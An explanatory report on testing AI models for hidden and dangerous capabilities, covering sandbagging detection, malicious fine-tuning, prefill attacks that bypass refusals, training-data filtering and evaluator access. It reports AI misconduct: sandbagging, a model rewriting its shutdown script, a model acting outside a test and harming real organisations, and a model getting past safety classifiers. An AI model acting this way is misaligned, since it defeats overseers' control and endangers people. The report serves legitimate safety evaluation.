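Adding noise to a model's weights requires no worked examples or training. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) added random numbers of increasing size to a model's weights and tested it after each increase. Noise makes an ordinary model perform worse, but a sandbagging model may improve at first if the noise disrupts the mechanism that makes it underperform before damaging the underlying ability. In one setting, noise restored the full performance of a large Mistral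 model.

If a model performs better when noise is added, that is a useful warning of sandbagging, because random damage rarely makes a model more capable. If it doesn't improve, that is much weaker evidence that it isn't sandbagging. When the sandbagging and the ability depend on the same weights, or the ability is more fragile, noise will ruin the ability without revealing it.

A white-box method isn't automatically better than a prompt, and white-box methods can differ greatly in how well they work. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting, steering and fine-tuning on password-locked models and on models locked more firmly with a method based on circuit breaking. Prompting recovered the hidden ability on multiple-choice questions for both kinds of model, while steering did not. On a programming task, only fine-tuning recovered the ability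 of the more firmly locked models.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) came closer to a real audit because the testers did not know which models were sandbagging. One team prepared five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and a second team tried to identify those models but could not do so reliably. Black-box methods failed when a model convincingly imitated a weaker one. Methods that read the activations were more promising but could also be fooled. Training on a single correct example consistently brought out the sandbagging models' full performance, but it sometimes also improved the honest models.

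Fine-tuning is therefore better at measuring a hidden ability than at proving that a model was hiding it. The measurement is usually enough for a release decision, because the developer needs to know what the model can do, whatever the reason for its earlier score. The main uncertainty is whether fine-tuning would unlock a model that learned to sandbag by itself as easily as one that researchers had locked in a short training run.

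There is little sign so far that released models sandbag. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the company's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found no sandbagging. But Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models might have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes.

### Stolen weights and fine-tuning services

If someone steals a closed model's weights, they can attack it in the same ways as an open-weight model. The developer can no longer filter their requests, close their accounts or update their copy. By testing the model, evaluators can estimate how much harm a thief could do, but not the chance of theft, which depends on the developer's security.

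If a model is protected only by refusal training, the developer rarely needs an elaborate attack to estimate the damage from theft. Evidence from open-weight models suggests that a thief would soon remove the refusals, and the developer can measure what the model could then do by testing its helpful-only version. Tampering attacks add more when the developer relies on unlearning or another safeguard inside the weights to limit that damage, because the helpful-only version may not show whether the safeguard would survive.

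A fine-tuning service carries a more ordinary risk, because customers can change the weights without stealing them. But the provider still controls the finished model and can test it before the customer gets access, refuse to serve it, or repair it.

The 2026 work on K-FADE, an unlearning method by McKinney and colleagues, shows how a repair might work. The method looks for a change to the weights that makes unwanted text less likely but barely affects the model's other answers:

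change to the weights = η*G*⁻¹*g*

Here *g* is the direction that reduces the probability of the unwanted text fastest, *G* measures how much each change to the weights would alter answers the model should keep, and η sets the step size. Dividing by *G* favours changes that have little effect on those answers.

Suppose a model has two weights and *g* is (1, 1), so both are equally useful for unlearning. But changing the first disturbs other answers 100 times as much as changing the second. With η = 0.1, a plain gradient step changes the weights by (0.1, 0.1), while the K-FADE step changes them by (0.001, 0.1). The K-FADE step achieves about half as much unlearning with a hundredth of the disturbance. In a real model *G* is far too large to compute exactly, so McKinney and colleagues approximate it.

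A provider can reapply this stored change after a customer fine-tunes the model. It worked better on fine-tuned models than stored changes from other unlearning methods did. McKinney and colleagues offer no formal guarantee. Their results concern unlearning, so they do not show that a provider could restore refusals in the same way.

A customer can only send prompts to the repaired model, so a test that stops after the fine-tuning attack would overstate the risk. Testers should fine-tune the model through the service, with any checks on the training data in place, apply the provider's repair, and then try to get harmful answers with prompts. Fine-tuning the weights directly is still the right test for theft, since a thief would have no reason to apply the repair.

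### The case for testing the product instead

The main argument against white-box attacks on closed models is that users only reach the model through its safeguards. For example, Anthropic's Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards allow Anthropic to offer Fable to all users. Organisations have to apply for Mythos through a verification programme.

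*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by thezvi, describes how the product visibly switched from Fable 5 to an older model when a classifier flagged a request. A tester who steered Fable 5's activations until it answered a dangerous biology question would not have learned whether the classifier would have caught that question. Developers can also update a classifier after release, as Anthropic did for Fable 5.1, so a classifier failure found today may not last.

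Testers also have limited time. Anthropic thanked the outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for results that often came with "a very rapid turnaround". If testers spend days perfecting a fine-tuning attack, they have less time to look for prompts that get past the filters, which is what real attackers will be doing.

Suppose the model answers 20% of a set of disguised harmful requests, and the filters miss 5% of them. If the two failures are unrelated, harmful answers reach the user for 1% of the requests. If the model answers every request that the filters miss, the figure is 5%. Removing all the model's refusals could not raise the figure above 5%, because the filters would still stop the other 95%.

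Testers can measure that ceiling by putting the filters in front of a helpful-only model and attacking the combination with prompts. Since the model never refuses, a harmful request can fail only because the filters stopped it or the model lacked the ability. Testers learn more about the product this way than by steering the bare model, and they need the developer's cooperation but don't have to attack the internals.

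But the ceiling only applies while the filters are on and cover the harm in question. Vetted Mythos users work with some filters relaxed, so the model's own behaviour matters more for them. The filters also target misuse by people, and may not stop a model from doing something harmful during a legitimate task.

The UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access and with the cybersecurity safeguards disabled. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, without being asked to. The testers found this failure without changing any activations or weights, so it supports testing without filters more than it supports white-box attacks.

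The filters are also not fully independent of the model when it acts as an agent. Anthropic monitored its staff's use of Mythos 5.1 and found that, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, the model got past a safety classifier or a faulty permission check to finish a user's task. A developer that relies on filters therefore needs to know whether its model tends to evade them, but a test may not reveal this if the model recognises that it is being tested.

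Some white-box tests of closed models are therefore more useful than others. Steering a model to remove its refusals adds little if the developer already has a helpful-only version and has tested the filters. Suppressing evaluation awareness addresses a weakness in the prompt tests, and it can take little compute. Running 100 honeypots once without steering, once for each of 14 directions and once for each of 10 random controls takes 2,500 runs. Fine-tuning to bring out hidden abilities takes more work, so it makes most sense when a low score on a dangerous capability would lead the developer to use weaker filters.

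## What should be tested before a model's weights are released?

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can modify a copy, and the developer can't recall the copies already released. Some users will carry out white-box attacks, so the case for testing these attacks before release is strongest for open-weight models.

Removing safeguards from open models is already common. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper (2025) counted about 7,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face that people had fine-tuned specifically to lack safeguards. Withdrawing a model after release achieves little. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* gives the example of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that people discovered, after its release, could produce child sexual abuse material. The official download eventually disappeared, but the model still circulates. A developer that finds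 a problem like this before release can still retrain the model or keep it behind an API.

### OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released its two gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the larger one as dangerous as they could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* calls this malicious fine-tuning. Other developers had recently estimated the danger of open models by measuring how often the released version refused unsafe requests, but an attacker can change that rate.

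The researchers assumed an attacker with technical expertise, specialist data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, who could not build a comparable model from scratch. They first used reinforcement learning to remove refusals, rewarding answers that complied with unsafe requests until the model refused almost none of them. The model kept its general ability.

For biology, the researchers also trained gpt-oss to browse the web as it reasoned, because browsing had helped earlier OpenAI models on similar tests. The training data combined public biology questions, including some from WMDP, with internal data on practical laboratory knowledge. In early experiments, the model was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so the researchers had another OpenAI model, o3, insert errors into published procedures and trained gpt-oss to find them.

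"Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs" compared a fine-tuned version of gpt-oss with a version of o3 that doesn't refuse, and with the open models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

| Biology test | What it measures | Compared with o3 | Compared with the open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | Practical knowledge that is hard to find in print | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
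| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in laboratory procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers on the stages of creating a biological threat | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| TroubleshootingBench | Fixing procedures that experts had used but never put online | Worse | Clearly better than all three |

A test of the unmodified model can be misleading. On Gryphon Free Response, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version scored above the human expert baseline of roughly 20%. The fine-tuned version still scored below the experts on fixing laboratory procedures.

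SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four further tests. On average, the fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss performed about as well as o3 and about three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing.

For cybersecurity, the researchers trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. They gave it a terminal and a web browser, and blocked sites that contained solutions. They then tested it on professional-level challenges it had not seen. Its score rose by less than the margin of error, and no version of gpt-oss beat o3. In five simulated networks, every model scored 0% without hints.

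The training probably helped less in cybersecurity than in biology because most of the biology gain came from removing refusals and adding the browser. The original gpt-oss never refused the cybersecurity tasks, and browsing turned up useful information only 4% of the time. Most failures came from general problems, such as wasting time or abandoning a promising approach. This suggests that testers with a small budget should remove refusals and give the model good tools before they pay for specialised training.

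The researchers also tried training the model on worked solutions and having it choose among several possible next steps. None of these methods added more than four percentage points. Repeated attempts were more promising, but the researchers estimated that an attacker would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional ones. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching public code for flaws, but could attract attention on a live system.

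A more determined attacker might still do better than OpenAI did. OpenAI's cybersecurity training data included no previously unknown flaws in real software, and the model used fairly simple tools. OpenAI also did not try to restore missing biology knowledge by continuing the model's pretraining.

### How the result informed the release

According to its model card, OpenAI tested before releasing gpt-oss whether an attacker could fine-tune the larger model to reach the "High" level in OpenAI's risk framework. A model reaches High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity.

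The other question was whether releasing gpt-oss would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. On most of the tests, another open model already scored the same as gpt-oss or close to it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* says these findings contributed to the decision to release.

OpenAI later relied on the same study when it released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models for classifying content. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* describes them as versions of gpt-oss fine-tuned without additional biology or cybersecurity data. Reusing a worst-case estimate is reasonable for a small change like this, but not for a more capable model.

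### Absolute risk and added risk

OpenAI's questions concern two different kinds of risk. Absolute risk is the harm that people could do with a model. Added risk, often called marginal risk, is the increase over what they could already do:

added risk = harm possible after the release − harm possible without it

The argument for judging a release by the risk it adds is that withholding a model prevents little harm if an equally capable one is already free to download. But many small increases can add up. Suppose the best open model scores 50 on a test of dangerous ability, serious harm becomes likely at 70, and developers regard an increase of two points as negligible. Ten releases in a row could each pass and together raise the best open model's score to 70. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* warns of this and recommends that developers also consider absolute risk.

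Absolute risk has risen quickly since then. NIST, the US standards agency, reports joint US and UK tests of Kimi K3, a 2026 open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. It completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, while the most capable US models averaged 28.5. Gpt-oss had achieved nothing without hints in the networks used in OpenAI's 2025 study, though those networks were different.

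Added risk is also easy to mismeasure. Suppose a new model scores 52 after malicious fine-tuning, and the best existing model scores 48 without it. The new model appears to add four points, but it adds nothing if fine-tuning would raise the existing model to 53. OpenAI did not fine-tune the open models it used for comparison, so it probably overstated the added risk of gpt-oss, which is a safer error than understating it. A developer that compared only unmodified models could understate the added risk if fine-tuning would raise its own model's score more than the others'.

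### Inkling

Thinking Machines Lab, a US company, released the weights of Inkling in July 2026. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes internal safety tests, outside testing and a fine-tuning study meant to bring out the model's worst-case capabilities. Four organisations tested the model before release:

- Scale AI looked for general misuse.
- Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, for example about self-harm.
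- FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, tried to elicit dangerous chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cybersecurity capabilities.
- Apollo Research tested for scheming, sabotage and evaluation awareness.

The company mainly considered how much risk Inkling would add, because it was not among the most capable models. The company did not treat matching existing models on dangerous capabilities as sufficient, and also considered whether Inkling's support for images and audio, or the ease of customising it, would make harmful capabilities easier to use. This is useful because two models with the same test score may not be equally helpful to a novice.

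Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) mentions "refusal-suppressed variants", which the company used to estimate what the model could do without its safeguards. The card concludes that Inkling posed no risk of material uplift beyond existing open models, but gives no scores for these variants.

The card does give scores for the unmodified model, and they show why refusal tests are a poor basis for deciding whether to release weights. On StrongREJECT, six open and three closed models all scored between 98.0% and 99.8%, even though anyone can strip the refusals from the open ones.

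The card also reports that Inkling sometimes complies with harmful requests phrased indirectly or as role-play, and recommends that companies add filters around it. This is good advice for a company building a product, but someone who wants harmful answers will leave the filters out.

### DeepSeek's conditions for releasing weights

On 3 December 2026, the Chinese developer DeepSeek published a summary of its policy on systemic risks. DeepSeek offers its models both as an online service and as downloadable weights. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), a model approved for the online service now needs a separate approval before DeepSeek can release its weights.

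*DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (赵, 2026) reports that DeepSeek will test models in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control. If DeepSeek plans to release a model's weights, it must repeat the tests with the online service's safeguards switched off.

Those safeguards can make a large difference. In a recent test by Concordia AI, a safety organisation, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 12% of the time with the provider's filters on and 40% of the time with them off, according to ChinaTechNews. Anyone who downloads the weights gets the model without the filters.

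Turning off the service's safeguards does not remove the refusals trained into the model. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (赵 and 刘, 2026) does not mention malicious fine-tuning among the required tests. If DeepSeek tests only the unmodified weights, it will not measure the versions people make after downloading them.

DeepSeek compares each model with the strongest open-weight model and with leading closed models, then assigns it to a tier. 刘 describes the tiers as follows:

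| Tier | Capability | Condition for releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Passes the applicable safety evaluations |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the closed frontier | Further analysis of whether it crosses a risk limit, strict safeguards and committee approval |
| L3 | At or above the closed frontier | A documented safety margin between the remaining risk and the limit, and committee approval |

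赵 adds that DeepSeek sets the tier separately for each risk area rather than by overall capability. A model could therefore be L3 in cybersecurity but L1 in biology. This is better than using one general score, which could hide a dangerous strength.

The scheme's weakness is that both comparison points change over time. If another developer releases a dangerous open model, DeepSeek's next model could be just as dangerous and still fall into L1, which does not require the further analysis. DeepSeek could avoid this by checking models in every tier against its absolute risk limits.

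The committee that approves L2 and L3 releases has at least seven members from DeepSeek's own management, safety, legal, product and other teams. It can invite outside experts when necessary. 刘 cautions that it is not yet clear whether companies will keep such commitments when safety conflicts with their commercial interests.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3, Moonshot tried to reduce the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks by removing related material from the training data. Moonshot did not want the release to extend what freely available models could do. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives results from the company's own test of the ability to exploit real software flaws.

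| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model kept about five-sixths of the improvement over Kimi K3.

The cuts made an important difference to the added risk. K3.1 Pro scored almost five points lower than V4.1-Flash, another open model, but would have scored almost five points higher without the cuts. The absolute risk is less reassuring, because the released model could still exploit four out of five of the flaws.

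The 81% also describes the model as released, and an attacker may be able to restore some of the missing ability. Maier (2026) infers in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that K3.1 Pro has the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training. If so, the cuts may not have removed what the base model had already learned about hacking. Testers could fine-tune the released model on hacking tasks and measure how much training it takes to reach 90.5%.

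### Supplying the start of the answer

*A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports tests by FAR.AI in which the model complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. When the testers also supplied the opening of the model's answer, using the same short text every time, it gave harmful help on up to 99.4% of requests.

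This is the prefill attack described earlier. It requires only control over the first words of the reply, not gradients, activations or training data. Anyone who runs the model has that control, but users of an ordinary chat window don't.

Kimi K3 is far too large to run on a home computer. Maier gives its size as 2.8 trillion parameters, which would take up 1.4 terabytes even at four bits each. Many attackers would have to rent hardware or find a host that lets them write the start of a reply, which is an obstacle but requires no skill in machine learning.

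A company can block prefills in its own API, but not on copies of the model that other people run. *Security Stress Test*, FAR.AI's report on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, points out that people with little skill can reuse one fixed text for many requests.

The 0.3% figure fairly reflects what happens when a user simply asks. The 99.4% figure is more relevant to releasing weights, although it is the highest rate the testers report, not an average. Because refusals are so easy to bypass, the main protection left is the limits of the model's knowledge and abilities. Prefills are also among the easiest attacks to run, so developers have little reason to skip them before release.

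### Filtering the training data

Moonshot's cuts are one example of filtering training data, which is usually done to the pretraining data, as described earlier. *Deep Ignorance* argues that even a fully jailbroken model is unlikely to help much with a subject it never learned.

*Deep Ignorance* tested this by removing text about potentially dangerous biology from the data before training its models. The filtered models did about as well as unfiltered ones on general tests but poorly on questions about hazardous biology. The paper reports that the filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text meant to restore the knowledge. By contrast, Che and colleagues undid most unlearning methods in 16 steps or fewer.

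Ten thousand steps are still not many for a well-funded attacker. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so training a 7-billion-parameter model on 300 million tokens takes about 1.3 × 10^19 operations, which one modern data-centre chip can do in less than a day. Finding 300 million tokens of suitable text is probably harder than paying for the computing, especially for a novice. Filtering may therefore be a better defence against unskilled attackers than against experts.

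Casper, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, estimates that filtering improves tamper resistance roughly tenfold. But Rosati and colleagues eliminated more than half of the benefit on unfamiliar questions by rescaling some of the filtered model's weights before fine-tuning it.

Filtering can also remove individual tokens, which is more precise than removing whole documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes using this method to suppress medical knowledge. Filtered models with 1.8 billion parameters were about as good at medicine as ordinary models trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging because the largest models are the most worrying. But this result only measures how little the models learned in pretraining, so it doesn't show how easily someone could teach them medicine afterwards.

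Partial filtering of pretraining data may do very little. OpenAI cut several biology datasets in gpt-oss's pretraining by about half. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained without this cut. After both models had been trained not to refuse, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict. One likely reason is that the same facts appear in many documents, so a model can still learn a fact from 50 documents after another 50 are removed. The two models may also have differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of filtering.

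Leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model is better suited to some dangers than to others. Making a biological weapon depends partly on specialised knowledge that a developer can try to leave out. Hacking depends much more on general programming skill, which developers want their models to have. This may be why K3.1 Pro could still solve 81% of the exploitation tasks after Moonshot's cuts. Thinking Machines Lab is likewise interested in filtering only for capabilities that depend on specialised knowledge, and calls even that an open research question.

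The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could use dangerous information when it was in the prompt, and fine-tuning tests alone would not detect this. A developer that relies on filtering should therefore give the fine-tuned model a search tool and relevant documents, as an attacker would. It should also report how much text and computing the testers needed to restore the capability, because filtering provides very little protection if a few hundred dollars and a public dataset are enough.

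## What access do evaluators need, and can it be given safely?

Outside testers of an unreleased or closed model can run only the attacks that the access granted by the developer allows. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that most outside evaluations are still done with black-box access.

### Six levels of access

The table lists six levels, roughly from least to most.

| Access | Tests it adds | What the developer risks |
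|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | Jailbreaks, and tests of ordinary behaviour and ability | Testers leak jailbreaks or train a rival model on the answers |
| Token probabilities and full reasoning text | Estimates of rare answers; signs that the model suspects a test | Testers learn details of the design and get better material for training a rival |
| A version without refusal training | Tests of dangerous abilities, and of the filters on their own | A tester, or someone with a tester's stolen login, uses it to cause harm |
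| Fine-tuning through an interface | Recovery of suppressed knowledge and hidden abilities | Harmful versions of the model; leaks of the data and methods that produce them |
| Reading and changing activations through an interface | Steering, probes and latent-space attacks; gradient-based prompt searches if the interface also returns gradients | Testers reconstruct parts of the weights or the architecture |
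| The weights themselves | Any attack, including weight editing | Permanent loss of control over the model |

The order is only rough, because developers worry about both losing trade secrets and helping someone do harm. Token probabilities reveal more about a model's design than a version without refusals does. But Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that a malicious tester could use the version without refusals to help with a cyberattack.

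Token probabilities can save testers a lot of sampling. Suppose a harmful reply would open with five particular tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.02, 0.5, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5 in turn. Multiplying these gives the whole opening a probability of one in 1,000. A tester who could only sample replies would need about 3,000 of them for a 95% chance of seeing that opening at least once.

The same numbers can reveal part of the model's design. A model's last step might turn an activation of 4,096 numbers into a score for each of 128,000 tokens. The scores can then vary in at most 4,096 independent directions, whatever the prompt. A tester can find the model's width by collecting all the scores for 5,000 prompts and counting the independent directions. Charnock and colleagues cite Carlini and colleagues, who extracted such details from commercial models.

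Charnock and colleagues group the possible kinds of access into three levels:

- AL1 includes prompts, the full reasoning text, a version without refusal training and the option to switch off the filters.
- AL2 adds fine-tuning, token probabilities and the filters' responses.
- AL3 adds full access to activations and gradients, training with the tester's own objective, and direct access to the filters.

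They suggest AL1 for minor updates, AL2 for large jumps in ability, and AL3 when the decision to release depends on the results. They consider AL2 clearly feasible for leading companies. AL2 would be a substantial improvement because it includes fine-tuning, which has often recovered hidden abilities when other methods failed. But it would not let outsiders suppress a model's awareness of being tested, since that requires changing the activations.

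Testers also need enough time. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues say that testers with three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests or rerun failed ones. Short testing periods are especially bad for white-box attacks, which need tuning for each model. Long testing periods can delay a release, and the model may change so much during testing that the results no longer apply to the version users get.

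### The argument for looking inside

Casper and colleagues argue that white-box access is useful even for testing a model that users will only ever prompt. Many black-box attacks are indirect versions of white-box ones. For example, some use large numbers of answers to estimate gradients that a tester with white-box access could compute directly. The two approaches also find different attacks, since people tend to write jailbreaks in ordinary language, while gradient searches often produce gibberish that nobody would think to try.

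Internal access could also provide evidence that a failure is absent, which is hard to do with prompts. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor checking whether a model panders to users' politics. The auditor could compare its answers to many liberal and conservative users and still miss some cases. If a classifier couldn't tell the two groups apart using the model's activations, that would be stronger evidence that the model treats them alike. The strength of that evidence depends on the classifier, because a simple one may miss information that the model stores in a complicated way.

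Some of their evidence comes from image models, which are easier to attack with gradients because pixels vary continuously. They acknowledge that black-box attacks on language models are competitive with white-box ones. Later results are also mixed. In an experiment by Beyer and colleagues, plain harmful requests predicted jailbreaks about as well as an embedding-space attack did. The case for deeper access is therefore stronger for finding hidden abilities and test awareness than for predicting jailbreaks.

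Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access, meaning information about how the developer built and tested the model:

- **Code and training settings.** Developers may spend weeks or months finding settings that make fine-tuning work, and auditors would otherwise have to repeat that effort.
- **Training data.** Auditors can look for dangerous material that the model may have learned. Researchers who searched widely used public datasets found child sexual abuse material that earlier checks had missed.
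- **Internal findings.** Auditors can concentrate on what the developer has not tested.

For white-box attacks, the code and settings are probably the most valuable of these, because a badly tuned attack can make a weak model look robust. But information can't replace access to the model. Charnock and colleagues note that a hidden trigger is very hard to find with prompts, even if the testers have the whole training dataset.

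### Working on the developer's premises

The simplest way to allow any attack without sending the weights anywhere is to bring the testers to the model:

1. The developer screens the testers, who sign confidentiality agreements.
2. They work in a secure room, on the company's machines and with no connection to outside networks.
3. They run whatever attacks they choose, while the system logs what they do.
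4. Someone checks the results for secrets before they leave the room.
5. The testers' accounts expire automatically at the end of the visit.

Other industries accept the burden of on-site visits. Casper and colleagues cite the International Atomic Energy Agency, which has more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities. Testers on site can change their methods as they learn about the model, which is useful for steering and fine-tuning. But visits take up staff time on both sides, and the developer may be able to see exactly what the testers try, which is a problem if it later trains the model to pass the same tests.

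### Sending the code to the model

A restricted interface lets testers work remotely. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box" access if testers can run any white-box method but cannot copy the weights. One proposal works as follows:

1. The developer gives the testers a mock model, which they can inspect and change freely.
2. The testers write their attack and get it working on the mock model.
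3. They submit the code, which runs on the real model on the developer's servers.
4. The interface returns the agreed results, such as answers and scores.

The attack may need several rounds on the real model, because a steering strength that works on the mock model may do nothing to the real one.

Deciding what the interface may return is also hard. Casper and colleagues think a small subset of the weights would probably be safe to share, while some activations might not be. Testers who can read the numbers going into and out of a weight matrix may be able to work out the weights. With a single weight, an input of 2 and an output of 6 show that the weight is 3. For a matrix with 4,096 inputs, 4,096 sufficiently different input activations and their outputs are enough to solve for every weight. Testers and developers will sometimes disagree about requests for this kind of access, so Casper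 and colleagues recommend a process for settling disputes.

A limit on outgoing data would help prevent testers from copying the weights. A model with 100 billion weights takes up 200 gigabytes at 16 bits each, while 100,000 answers of 500 words come to about 0.3 gigabytes. Testers could therefore report a large study in full without sending out enough data to contain the weights. They could still train another model to imitate the answers, but ordinary prompt testing carries the same risk.

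### Secure hardware

With on-site work and interfaces, the testers have to trust the developer's computers. A secure enclave, a protected part of a processor, can reduce the trust that each side needs. In a typical arrangement:

1. Both sides agree on the program that will run the test.
2. The enclave loads the program, and the chip signs a fingerprint of it.
3. Each side checks the signature and fingerprint, to make sure that the enclave is genuine and contains the agreed program.
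4. The developer sends the encrypted model and the testers send their encrypted test. Only the enclave can unlock them.
5. The program runs and releases only the agreed results.

*Double Blind Evals* (2026) reports the first live use of such a system to test a proprietary model on a closed benchmark. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute and MLCommons ran private tests on Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in an enclave on Nvidia H100 chips. In another trial, Singapore's AI safety institute used a private set of prompts designed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore.

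These trials are good evidence that both sides can keep their secrets when testers only prompt the model. They did not include tampering with the model's internals. An enclave could also run steering or fine-tuning code, but the two sides would still have to agree on which results could safely leave it. The testers would need to check that the model in the enclave was the one users would get, perhaps by comparing its fingerprint with that of the released version.

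In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that privacy-preserving tools probably needed to become easier to operate and more efficient on large computations before anyone could rely on them at scale. Enclaves also required all parties to be online at the same time. The trial used Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models, so it provides little evidence about the cost of fine-tuning a leading model this way.

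### Theft and trade secrets

Developers have good reason to worry about handing out weights. In February 2023, Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full weights soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. The leak is a strong argument against sending copies to testers, but a weaker one against letting them attack a model that stays on the developer's servers.

In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) rate the risks of different kinds of access to closed models. They work with RUSI, a British defence think tank, and drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. Google supported the project. The table gives some of their ratings.

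| Access | Theft of the model | Harmful changes to the model | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and outputs | Medium | Not applicable | High | Low |
| Reading the internals | High | Not applicable | Medium | High |
| Changing the internals | Medium | High | High | Medium |

Hurel and colleagues conclude that permission to change a model's internals is the riskiest kind of access overall, though they describe their ratings as indicative. The danger depends heavily on which copy the testers change. A hidden trigger in the version customers use would affect all of them. But testers only need a separate copy to tamper with a closed model, and a trigger there would affect nobody if the developer deleted that copy after the test.

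Reading a model's internals is rated a high theft risk largely because someone could take the weights directly. An interface that prevents this is much safer than giving evaluators the files, so the risk of theft doesn't justify refusing all white-box tests.

Testers who work for several companies could also pass on trade secrets, even unintentionally. Casper and colleagues reply that employees may pose a greater risk, since AI companies regularly recruit from one another. Financial auditors already see their clients' secrets under confidentiality clauses and rules on conflicts of interest. AI auditing is not yet as established a profession, so companies would have to rely more on contracts to protect their secrets.

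Companies also have less respectable reasons to refuse access. Casper and colleagues note that a deeper audit could expose weaknesses or poor risk management and lead to legal liability.

Theft is a much smaller concern when the developer is about to publish the model's weights. A leak would still matter if the tests might persuade the developer not to publish, but otherwise it would only make the weights public sooner.

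### Staff time and qualified testers

Engineers have to set up secure access, supervise it and answer questions. Charnock and colleagues suggest a single contact person for the testers, and standard terms so that companies don't have to negotiate each evaluation from scratch. These would reduce the burden, but it would still be harder for a small developer to manage than for a large one.

A shortage of skilled testers may be harder to fix. Two teams got very different results from steering GPT-oss-20B, and an inexperienced team with full access could still miss a serious weakness and report no problem. Casper and colleagues warn that poor audits can do harm by creating unwarranted trust in a system. Because skilled testers are scarce, it makes sense to give the deepest access to a few teams, for the models where a mistake would matter most.

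### Making a harmful version

A successful fine-tuning attack produces a model that will help with dangerous requests. If the model stays on the developer's servers, the developer can restrict who uses it and delete it afterwards. Many developers already make versions without refusals for their own tests, so letting outsiders use one often just gives more people access to a kind of model that already exists. But fine-tuning on specialist data could create a more capable version than the developer had before.

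Hurel and colleagues recommend security screening, logs, and logins that expire automatically. They also want contracts that require testers to report dangerous abilities to the developer within a set number of hours.

A test can also cause harm even if nothing leaks, as happened in AISI's cybersecurity tests of Claude Mythos 5. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says the institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident. It then tightened control of internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and reviewed how it designs them. By 1 October it was able to resume most of its evaluation work.

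### Letting the developer run the attacks

As a compromise, the developer could attack its own model and let outsiders check the work. This would avoid most of the security problems, and the people who know the model best would run the attacks. OpenAI did something like this when it had SecureBio test its fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss.

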